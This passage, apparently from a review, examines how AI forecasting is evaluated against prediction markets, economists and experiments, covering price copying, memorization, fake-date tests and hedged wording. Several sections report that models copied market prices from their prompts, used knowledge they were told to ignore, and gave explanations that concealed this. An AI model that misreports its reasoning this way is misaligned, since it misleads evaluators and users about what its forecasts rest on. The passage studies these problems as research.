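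*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what traders would have earned on Kalshi by following election models built on polls. In the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million, following any of these models would have lost money, even before fees. Only one model clearly beat Kalshi, and it did so in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and made up less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. Market prices are therefore a much weaker baseline when few people trade.

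Prices for the same event can also differ between markets. A trader who used Polymarket's prices to bet against Kalshi's would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest. A forecasting system could likewise beat one market by copying another's prices.

ForecastBench calls four sources markets, but only Polymarket uses real money. Two of the others, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, combine people's forecasts without any trading.

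A little algebra shows what beating the price requires. If $t$ is the event's true chance, $m$ the price and $p$ the forecast, the forecaster's expected Brier score minus the market's is

$$(p-t)^2-(m-t)^2$$

If the market price equals the true probability, a forecast's expected Brier score is worse than the price's by the squared distance between the two, so a forecast 10 points away scores 0.01 worse. If the price is 60% and the true probability is 70%, any forecast between 60% and 80% has a better expected score than the price. A forecast of 85% has a worse one, even though the forecaster was right that the price was too low.

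### What models gain from seeing the price

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard allows market prices in models' prompts, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models had simply copied them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The prices in the prompt were typically ten days old by the deadline, so a model with search could have done better by copying newer ones.

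Copying market prices also hid some of the models' progress. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year when the prompt included prices and by 0.036 a year when it did not.

ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared the results on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% earns a score of 50. The last column converts the index back to a Brier score.

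| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price from the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |

Seeing the market price improved the median score in 29 of 30 runs, but the typical model would have scored even better by submitting that price unchanged.

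Language models may know more about these events than the score of 51.5 implies. The test used bare models without news, and many market questions depend on recent developments. The figure also covers both weak and strong models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the 2024 round, gained much less from seeing the platforms' forecasts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a similar experiment on 100 events from Kalshi. Models did best when given both news and prices, and worst when given neither. With prices alone, they did only slightly worse than with both, but their accuracy varied more.

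### Why resemblance does not prove copying

A model's forecasts can correlate highly with market prices even if the model didn't copy them. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices close to 0 or 100%, and two competent forecasters working separately will agree on most of those. For GPT-4.5, however, the exact matches and the tiny median distance from the market price make copying the most plausible explanation.

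The evidence is less clear for outside entries. Red-lizard, an anonymous entry in the top 30, came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its questions. It may have copied prices from its prompts, found current ones through search, or reached similar numbers from the news. Dominus acknowledges that the data don't show which of these happened, because outside teams don't publish their prompts. A better test would be to give a system different prices for the same question and measure how far its forecast moves.

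### How 527 entries did against the price

In August 2026, Dominus tested all 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because, when enough forecasters take part, some will appear to beat the price by luck. If all 527 entries were exactly as accurate as the price, about 13 would still beat it by a margin that a single entry would reach by luck only 2.5% of the time. Most entries were so much less accurate than the price that luck could hardly have put them ahead. Dominus found two entries that beat the price, about as many as luck alone would produce among the 90 that were not clearly worse.

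Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of those a researcher reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 527 tests, the smallest has to be below about 0.0001 to count as a finding by itself, and the limit rises with each rank. The best entry, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.004, which would have counted only if at least 43 entries had done about that well.

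This result depends on testing for winners and losers separately. The two winners would probably have passed a single correction for both, because hundreds of clear losers would have raised the p-value cutoff. But that correction would also have allowed about 22 false findings among some 440, so both winners could have been flukes.

Dominus is a pseudonym, but the code is public and the main parts of the analysis match the institute's documentation. Bastani and colleagues describe the same measure of difficulty for market questions and the same delay in the prices given to models. The significance tests are Dominus's own work.

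The documentation also shows a problem with the headline claim that 442 entries did worse than "the price they were handed". The tests use the adjusted score, which relies on the due-date price. That price is more accurate than the older one in the prompt, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions where both are known. An entry that repeated the price in its prompt could therefore count as worse than the market. The 527 also appear to include runs in which the models never saw a price. A separate count on the published leaderboard avoids the first problem by using the price from the prompt, and 204 of 273 entries scored no better than that price. This comparison does not test for significance, but it supports the conclusion that most entries do not improve on the market price.

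The same problem affects the results for the two winners, Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Both beat the newer price, so they probably beat the older one by slightly more.

Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's chosen baseline since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July because it already led on largely the same data. Ninety entries were not clearly worse than the price. If they had no real advantage and their results were independent, the chance of at least one having a p-value as low as Cassi's would be about 30%.

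The superforecasters saw the market price too, on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So their lead measures what they added to the price, not how well they would forecast without it. Cassi's lead means that it did more than repeat the price in the prompt, but it may have used newer prices or prices from other markets.

### Federal Reserve decisions

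US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions are a hard test for anyone trying to beat a market, because many professional investors trade on them. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which Kalshi did better than professional forecasters.

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on these decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper used a backtest that began with the November 2024 meeting and took precautions against leakage. The AI system was about as accurate as the market.

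The system's written explanations suggest that it performed about as well as the market because it relied on market prices. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that calculates probabilities from futures prices among its starting points. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet identify when the market was wrong. However, a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its forecast.

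Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently predicted Fed decisions more accurately than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at one point below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024–2025. Good Judgment sells these forecasts, but the comparisons come from the Financial Times.

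The July backtest can have covered only about 14 Fed meetings, because the Fed schedules eight a year. Suppose the market gave the expected decision a 92% chance each time, and 92% was exactly right. All 14 decisions would go as expected about 31% of the time, and when that happened, a forecaster who always said 100% would appear to have beaten the market. So a perfect run over so few meetings can't show whether 92% or 100% was better calibrated.

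### When a better Brier score loses money

Prophet Arena, the benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measures forecasting accuracy and betting returns. It collects live questions from Kalshi and gives every model the same news and market prices. For each contract, it simulates a one-dollar bet on whichever side is cheaper relative to the model's forecast. The return is the average payout per dollar, so a model needs more than 1.00 to make a profit.

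The table covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Payout per dollar (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 (± 0.042) |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 (± 0.043) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 (± 0.052) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 (± 0.101) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 (± 0.053) |
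| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 (± 0.040) |

Every forecaster would have lost money. Among the models, Grok 4 ranks second on Brier score but fourth on returns, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranks third on Brier score and second on returns. Their margins of error overlap, so these differences in rank may be noise. Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had higher returns than the market baseline in this table, and neither lead is clear, despite the paper's claim that leading models consistently earned more than the baseline. The baseline's return means little because the baseline repeats the market price. Neither side of a bet is then a better buy than the other, so its bets depend on how the program breaks ties.

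All five models have a lower ECE than the market price, including Llama 4 Scout, which has the worst Brier score and the worst return. Good calibration therefore did not lead to good returns. The results are also limited evidence about social and economic forecasting, because 76% of the events were about sport.

The comparison with the market also depended on timing. Several models were more accurate than the price long before an event resolved, but the price became more accurate in the final hours as traders reacted to news. The researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours for this reason.

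An example from the paper shows that Brier scores and returns can rank models differently. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and the market price is 50%. Model A forecasts 45% and model B forecasts 90%. A's forecast is closer to the true chance, so it has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But A's forecast leads to a bet on "no", which returns 80 cents per dollar on average, while B's leads to a bet on "yes", which returns $1.20. This kind of bet only requires B's forecast to be on the right side of the price, so being far too confident doesn't lower B's return.

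Other ways of betting do penalize overconfidence. A bettor can divide each dollar in proportion to the forecast, putting $p$ on "yes" and $1-p$ on "no". If the event happens, the dollar becomes $p/m$, and the logarithm of that is

$$\ln p-\ln m$$

This is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the market's, the same comparison Metaculus uses in its head-to-head scores. In the example, a bettor who kept reinvesting would typically lose about 2.5% per bet with A's forecasts and 25% with B's. B's forecasts still give the higher expected payout on any single bet, but the large losses would ruin a bettor who kept reinvesting.

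*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) develops a more general betting strategy that links profit to accuracy. In a live trial on Kalshi, an agent using Google's Gemini 3 earned 24.2% after the researchers trimmed the data, but it traded for only 26 days in 129 markets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasts fixed and found that better rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk improved the results, so two systems with identical forecasts can have very different profits.

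### Trading profits as evidence

The best-known success is that of Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that he used AI tools to trade on Kalshi. According to Hindustan Times, he turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

If prices were fair and there were no fees, a trader with no advantage would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into that much, whatever the betting strategy. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the trader had been chosen in advance. But this trader became known because he won, and millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. Nobody knows how many of them took similar risks and lost their stake. He probably had some advantage, but it could have come from reacting faster to news or from choosing and sizing bets well.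 He was also a person using AI tools, so his result doesn't show how well any model forecasts by itself.

FutureSearch, by comparison, gained 6% on a Kalshi portfolio of $100,000 between June and September 2026. The smaller percentage gain doesn't mean that its forecasts were worse than Summer's, because a trader with $35 can multiply the money through a few risky bets in markets with little trading, where a much larger order would push the price against the buyer. The 6% gain isn't clear evidence of skill either. If FutureSearch had made 100 independent bets of $1,000 at even odds with no advantage, a typical chance fluctuation would have been $10,000 in either direction, more than its gain of about $6,000.

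Losses attract less attention than profits. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays past trading on Kalshi-style markets, an agent built on a language model traded aggressively and lost heavily. An agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded less often.

Even a long record of profits would not establish calibration, because a trader can make money by correctly judging whether a price is too high or too low, even if its own probabilities are far too extreme. A convincing record would include every forecast and bet from a start date announced in advance, so that others could score the probabilities separately from the trades.

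Market prices may also reflect human judgment less as more AI systems trade. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon, though he has a commercial interest in that prediction. If he is right, a model that matches the market price will increasingly be matching other models instead of a human crowd.

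## Economic statistics, expert panels and social experiments

Most prediction-market questions are about whether something will happen. Economists more often want a number, such as next year's inflation rate, and social scientists want the size of an effect, such as how far a message shifts public opinion. ForecastBench turns economic series into yes/no questions, but most economists who test language models ask for the number. A single number has no probability attached, so researchers can measure its accuracy but not its calibration.

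### Calibration when the answer is a number

A forecaster can express uncertainty about a number by giving an interval. An 80% interval of 3.0% to 3.6% for inflation means the forecaster sees an 80% chance that inflation will fall in that range. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, and over many 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster's coverage will be about 80%. Coverage of 60% would mean the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident, while coverage of 95% would mean they are too wide.

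Coverage has the same weakness as the expected calibration error, because a forecaster can get it right without knowing anything. Giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time produces coverage of 80%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper score that prevents this. For an 80% interval from $l$ to $u$, the penalty is

$$(u-l)+10\times(\text{distance from the interval to the outcome})$$

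where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Suppose one forecaster gives 3.0% to 3.6% and another gives 2.5% to 4.1%. If inflation comes in at 3.4%, the penalties are 0.6 and 1.6, so the narrow interval wins. At 3.8%, they are 2.6 and 1.6, and the wide one wins.

Measuring coverage takes a lot of data. Over 100 independent outcomes, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and a monthly statistic needs more than eight years to produce 100 outcomes.

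There is little evidence on how well calibrated language models' forecast intervals are. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) cites a study of stock-return forecasts in which models extrapolated too much from recent performance, as people do, but gave better-calibrated intervals than people. When a model is asked the same question 100 times, the spread of its answers shows how consistent it is. This can't replace asking the model for an interval, because a model that answers 3.2% every time may still be wrong.

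### What GPT-4o remembers about the economy

Inflation and employment figures appear in many news reports and tables, so a model can learn them during training and later seem to forecast them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory by giving it only the name of a US statistic and a date, and asking for the value. They compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for the months after its announced training cutoff of October 2023.

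The table shows the average error in percentage points and how often the model's answer was on the correct side of a threshold, such as 2.5% for GDP growth or 3% for inflation.

| Statistic | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff | Correct side before | Correct side after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 96% | 40% |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 98% | 47% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 | 99% | 53% |
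| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 | 99% | 29% |

The government publishes the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point, so if the model also answered in tenths, an average error of 0.03 points means that at least 70% of its answers were exactly right. Its memory was best for recent years. For the monthly change in US payrolls, the average error was 66% over the whole period before the cutoff, but 0.00% over the last nine years of that period.

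The results after the cutoff are much less certain because they cover only 17 months, and the 40% for GDP growth was probably two correct answers out of five. They are also a poor measure of how well GPT-4o could forecast, since the researchers gave it no recent figures. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. For inflation after the cutoff, its confidence had a 0.70 correlation with its error, so it tended to be more confident when it was further from the truth.

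A second test shows how a small average error can hide the difference between memory and forecasting. The researchers gave GPT-4o the last two closing values of the S&P 500 and asked for the next one. The share of moves whose direction it predicted correctly fell from 81% before the cutoff to 54% after it, which is not clearly better than chance. The average error rose only from 0.50% to 0.64%, but the index rarely moves far in a day, so repeating the last value also gives a small error.

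### Telling the model to forget

Many researchers try to prevent recall by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They put the instruction in the system message (which holds a developer's standing instructions), the user's message, or both.

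| Where the instruction appeared | Refusals for 2011–2023 | Error when it answered | Correct side of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 1 of 51 | 0.05 points | 98% |
| User's message only | 32 of 50 | 0.61 points | 67% |
| Both | 38 of 51 | 0.59 points | 69% |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message. The model was even more accurate for the years it was supposed to ignore than for 1990–2010, where its error was 0.11 points. Putting the instruction in the user's message led to many refusals and worse answers. But a similar instruction in the user's message failed for the S&P 500. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to use anything it knew from after the previous day, its average error for dates before the cutoff rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

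Even the refusals and worse answers don't show that the instruction worked. A model that gives a poor forecast for 2015 may be ignoring the later data it was trained on, but it may also be withholding the answer or imitating a forecaster in 2010. The researchers prove that outputs alone can't distinguish these possibilities. A correct answer is just as ambiguous, because it could come from forecasting skill or from memorized outcomes. They reach the same conclusion about extra training meant to make a model forget.

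Removing names and dates from a text doesn't reliably prevent a model's recall. GPT-4o identified the company in every anonymized earnings call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time.

Other economists think leakage from training data is manageable. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using these models in econometrics, argues that researchers can deal with it through their choice of model and research design. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent predictive power comes from memorized outcomes. Such a test is useful because models memorize some outcomes better than others. GPT-4o recalled the share prices of large companies much better than those of small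 ones, so a backtest on small companies may be less contaminated. However, failing to detect memorization doesn't prove there is none, since a different prompt might reveal it.

### The same economy with a different date

*Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), presents a way to detect this kind of contamination without asking the model to recall anything. In one prompt, they tell the model that the date is May 15, 2005, and that the US interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. They tell it to use no other knowledge from after May 15, 2002, and ask for the interest rate a year ahead.

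Kimi-K2, one of the models tested, answered 5.0%, which was the actual rate in May 2006. Its explanation was that, judging by the 1990s, the Federal Reserve would probably raise rates by a quarter of a point at each of its eight meetings. The explanation is sensible and contains nothing from after 2002, so we can't tell from this answer alone whether the model worked out the figure or remembered it.

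The researchers therefore ran a second version of the prompt that kept the same statistics and 2002 limit but gave today's date as February 15, 2030. A model that follows the instruction should make the same forecasts in both versions, because both contain the same information. If it draws on training data about 2005 and 2006, its forecasts may differ, because it has no such data about 2030.

They repeated this for 80 dates from May 2005 to February 2025 and for inflation, GDP growth and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. For every date and variable, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, then shuffled the forecasts between the groups 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap that large.

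All three models tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three variables, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With the statistics for November 2008, when growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%, every model gave lower forecasts under the real date. The models treated the figures as the start of a recession under that date, but focused more on inflation under the 2030 date. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no forbidden events, so someone reading only the explanations would have had little reason to suspect the model of using them.

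A second test moves the limit on the model's knowledge up to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. It can also detect what the researchers call context bias. A model's training data may contain information about the pandemic, the government's response and the public mood in May 2021, which can inform a forecast for that month even if the model uses nothing from later. The model will lack such background for dates after its release, so its accuracy on past dates will overstate its accuracy on future ones. All three models failed this test too. One of Qwen3's forecasts for August 2008 referred to the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

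A model could also fail because the date itself affects its answers. To check, the researchers set the limit at August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and varied only the forecast date, up to 2035. In most cases the forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. But Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. With the February 2025 statistics, changing the date alone also moved some of its forecasts about as much as switching from a real to a fake date. These exceptions can't explain the large differences around 2008 and 2020.

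The tests show that a model's forecasts depend on something other than the information it was supposed to use. Because the tests don't measure how much this improves the model's accuracy, nobody can use the results to correct a contaminated backtest.

### Forecasts that memory can't help

The same problem undermines some comparisons with professional forecasters. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici reported in 2024 that Google's PaLM had forecast US inflation for 2019–2023 with smaller errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Eliseev and Seleznev list this among the studies that tested models on years covered by their training data and relied on instructions to ignore information from after the forecast date. The professionals did not know the outcomes when they made their forecasts, so PaLM's smaller errors may be partly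 due to its memory of the data.

One solution is to train models only on text written before a fixed date. Eliseev and Seleznev cite a series of such models, each with a different cutoff year. A researcher could ask the 2007 model about 2008 without worrying that its training data covered the crisis. But training a new model for every year is expensive, so these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones, and their forecasts may be weak evidence of what a large model could do.

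Using only data published after a model's release also avoids the problem, but two years provide only eight quarterly growth figures. Someone who guesses at random whether growth will be above or below a threshold has a 14% chance of getting at least six of the eight right. Because such a small sample can miss a large drop in accuracy after the cutoff, Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting results from before the cutoff and adding a small later sample as a check.

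*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test instead. For six months, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 used web search to estimate 16 US statistics every hour. The estimates for March consumer prices, for example, began at the end of March and ended when the government published the figure on April 10. Economists call this nowcasting, because the period being estimated is over or nearly over and only the official figure is missing. It is easier than forecasting inflation a year ahead.

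The researchers compared the models with the median of Bloomberg's survey of economists and with nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks. To combine 16 different statistics into one score, they used the stock market's reaction to each release. Suppose economists expect inflation of 3.0%, a model says 3.1%, and past data suggest that a surprise of that size lowers share prices by 0.3%. The model's estimate then implies a fall of 0.3%, while the economists' implies no change. If shares fall by 0.5%, the squared errors are 0.04 for the model and 0.25 for the economists. The score is

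$$\frac{\text{economists' squared error}-\text{model's squared error}}{\text{economists' squared error}+\text{model's squared error}}$$

with the errors summed over all releases. In this example it is 0.21 / 0.29 = 0.72. Zero means that the model did as well as the economists.

GPT-5 tied with the economists overall, although the results varied widely between statistics. A model could tie by copying the economists' median, but the researchers ran three tests for this and found no evidence of it. GPT-5 may have had slightly newer information, because the score used its last estimate before each release, while the economists gave theirs during the final week.

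A tie on this score is weak evidence that the models and the economists are equally accurate. Share prices move for many reasons, even in the half hour after a release. If surprises in the statistics explained 20% of the variation in those movements, a model that predicted every figure exactly would score only about 0.11. That would be only slightly higher than the score of a model that matched the economists, and the noise in six months of price changes could easily hide a real difference in accuracy.

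The same study simulated hourly one-dollar bets on the range of values containing the model's estimate. Several models were competitive with the Federal Reserve banks' nowcasts of GDP and unemployment. But these bets depend only on the model's single best estimate, so the returns don't measure calibration.

### Agreeing with economists

Many economic questions never get an official answer. Since 2011, a panel of leading academic economists, long known as the IGM panel, has voted on statements about subjects such as trade, taxes and monetary policy. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 language models with 45,983 individual responses to 885 of these statements from 2011 to 2026. Each model chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

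The study counts an answer as accurate if it matches the economists' most common choice. By this measure, Gemini 3.0 Flash was accurate 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6% and Grok 4.1, in last place, 45.2%. The economists matched their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. This means that the models are good at identifying the majority view, but it doesn't make them better economists than the panel, since an economist may have good reasons for disagreeing with colleagues.

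The majority view can also be wrong. If most economists agree that a tariff will raise prices and prices then fall, a model that agreed with them counts as fully accurate in this study but would lose points in a forecasting tournament. Other statements, such as the claim that a policy would leave most people better off, may never resolve.

The models did worse on statements that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul measured each model's error as the distance between its answer and the economists' most common answer on the five-point scale. When the standard deviation of the economists' votes was one point higher, the average error was 0.43 points larger. The models also did slightly worse on newer statements, but most of that trend disappeared once they accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty.

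Part of this effect comes from the way the study measures accuracy. Suppose 40% of the panel agrees with a statement, 35% is uncertain and 25% disagrees. A model that answers "uncertain" counts as wrong, even though that answer is reasonable when the profession is divided. A fairer measure for such statements would score the model's prediction of how all the votes will split.

The researchers looked for memorization by comparing errors just before and just after the training cutoffs of two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 points at the cutoff (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's barely changed (p = 0.664). They describe this as a difference between model families, but one model from each company isn't enough to establish that. The two estimates also don't clearly differ from each other, since the p-value for the difference is about 0.09 if they are treated as independent.

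The confidence results also need care, because they treat a confidence of 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance of matching the majority, and the prompt didn't ask for that chance. Scored this way, Grok 4.1 looks badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 8.4 and an accuracy of 45.2%. GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of only 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the economists. But an economist who knowingly takes a minority position and gives it a 9 may be sure of the economics and equally sure that most colleagues disagree. The economists' 0.22 therefore doesn't measure how well they judge their own chances of being right.

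Gürdal and Torul also looked for stronger opinions in the reasoning behind the models' cautious answers. The economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time, and the models almost never did. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a typical justification for each of the five answers to every statement, then used a program that measures similarity of meaning to see which one each model's own reasoning most resembled. On average, this comparison gave "strongly agree" 22.3% of the weight. They conclude that the models' reasoning expresses stronger opinions than their answers do.

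A simpler explanation is that the method can't reliably distinguish "agree" from "strongly agree", because the arguments for both are often the same. Under this method, GPT-5.2's match with the economists falls from 63.6% to 34.9%, and the match also drops sharply for every other model. The measure therefore seems too noisy to reveal a hidden degree of belief.

On average, two of the models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two of the economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Asking several models therefore adds less than asking several economists, just as combining hundreds of similar bots added little in the Metaculus tournaments.

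### Predicting experiments and new ventures

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 couldn't have read about, so memorized results are unlikely to explain its performance.

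However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because it would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly twice the true value. A high correlation across many experiments also doesn't guarantee a good ranking within one of them. For example, a health agency may need to choose the best of five messages about the same vaccine, and their effects may differ much less than effects from unrelated experiments.

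In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) cite earlier work in which a language model's ratings of start-up pitches correlated at about 0.5 with those of venture capitalists. They point out that this correlation can't show whether either was right, so they tested models on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. They registered the models' predictions online before the outcomes were known.

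The models read anonymized summaries of about 500 words that left out how much money a project had already raised. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, and predicted which would raise more. Its ranking was based on the number of wins each project had across these 870 comparisons. The researchers built another ranking from the judgments of 346 managers, who made three comparisons each. Three investors with business-school training also ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without digital tools.

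| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | more than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers' pooled ranking | 0.19 | 85% |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. Its lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), especially since the researchers picked the best of about 20 models after seeing the results.

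The managers are also a weak benchmark, because their ranking combines little more than one judgment per comparison, from hundreds of people who each saw only six projects. A single model, by contrast, judged all 870 comparisons. Even so, the managers were good at spotting the biggest successes. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. Those five most successful projects took in nearly 90% of all the money, so an investor would gain more from finding them than from ranking the other 25 correctly.

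Csaszar and colleagues found that merging the rankings of several models, or of models and people, generally did no better than using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would do best. In a second test on 26 other projects, without human forecasters, the leading models again did well, but the models' standings in the two tests correlated at only about 0.54. Someone choosing a model in advance might still be safer using a merged ranking.

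In this test, a forecaster could also rank the projects perfectly while badly misjudging how much money they raised. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926. Suppose a forecaster had predicted $40,000 for the least successful project, $41,000 for the next, and so on up to $69,000 for the most successful. The rank correlation would be a perfect 1, but the lowest prediction would be 4,000 times the actual amount and the highest would be about $413,000 too low. The models never predicted amounts or gave probabilities, so their success in ranking the projects doesn't show whether they could have done either.

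## Hedging words and the probability behind them

Much of what language models write about the future can't be checked against outcomes the way a ranking of Kickstarter projects can, because the models often express uncertainty in words. A model asked about next year's economy may answer that a recession is "possible, though much remains uncertain". That answer fits a probability of 15% as well as one of 60%, and a company deciding whether to hire would act differently at those two probabilities.

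### What a hedge can express

Hedges are phrases, such as "possible" and "much remains uncertain", that weaken a claim without giving a number. A hedge may express a credence, meaning that the writer gives the claim a middling probability, but it can also have other causes. One is thin evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times gives heads 50% and won't change that after one more toss, while someone who knows nothing about Peru's economy might also give a recession there 50% but move to 15% after reading one article. Another cause is politeness, as when an adviser who is sure that a plan will fail writes that the client "may wish to reconsider". A language model may also hedge because its training favored cautious sentences on that kind of subject.

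A model's wording may reflect a learned style instead of its knowledge. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of methods that infer a model's confidence from its wording.

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) draws on linguists' work to distinguish several kinds of hedge. "Inflation will be about 3%" makes the claim less precise, "I think inflation will be 3%" weakens the speaker's commitment to it, and "according to the central bank" attributes it to a source. Of these, "I think" bears most directly on how likely the speaker considers the claim to be, but it doesn't specify a probability.

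Counting hedging words doesn't give the probability either. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses two word lists to measure the uncertainty in written justifications for inflation forecasts. It subtracts the number of confident terms, such as "clearly", from the number of hedging terms, such as "might", and divides by the length of the text. "Inflation might rise, but it is unclear whether it will last" has four hedging terms in 11 words, so it scores 364 per thousand words. Changing "rise" to "fall" reverses the forecast but doesn't change the score.

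### Why hedged text can't be scored

Computing a Brier score requires a numerical probability. Suppose a model's forecast is that a recession is "likely", and everyone agrees that "likely" means 55% to 85%. The squared error is then between 0.0225 and 0.2025 if the recession comes, and between 0.3025 and 0.7225 if it doesn't. Someone defending the forecast can claim that "likely" meant 85% if the recession comes and 55% if it doesn't. "Possible" leaves even more room, because it rules out little more than 0%.

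A long record of hedged forecasts can still show how well a model's words separate events that happen from events that don't. Suppose 70 of the 100 events that a model called "likely" happened, and 20 of the 100 that it called "unlikely". The words separate these events well, and the discrimination term in Murphy's decomposition, which depends only on those frequencies, is 0.0625. The calibration term can't be calculated without the probability behind each word. The record helps with the next forecast only if the model uses "likely" in the same way on new subjects.

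### How readers take probability words

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described this problem in a 1964 essay. In 1951 an official estimate had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed tying each word to a range of probabilities, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points.

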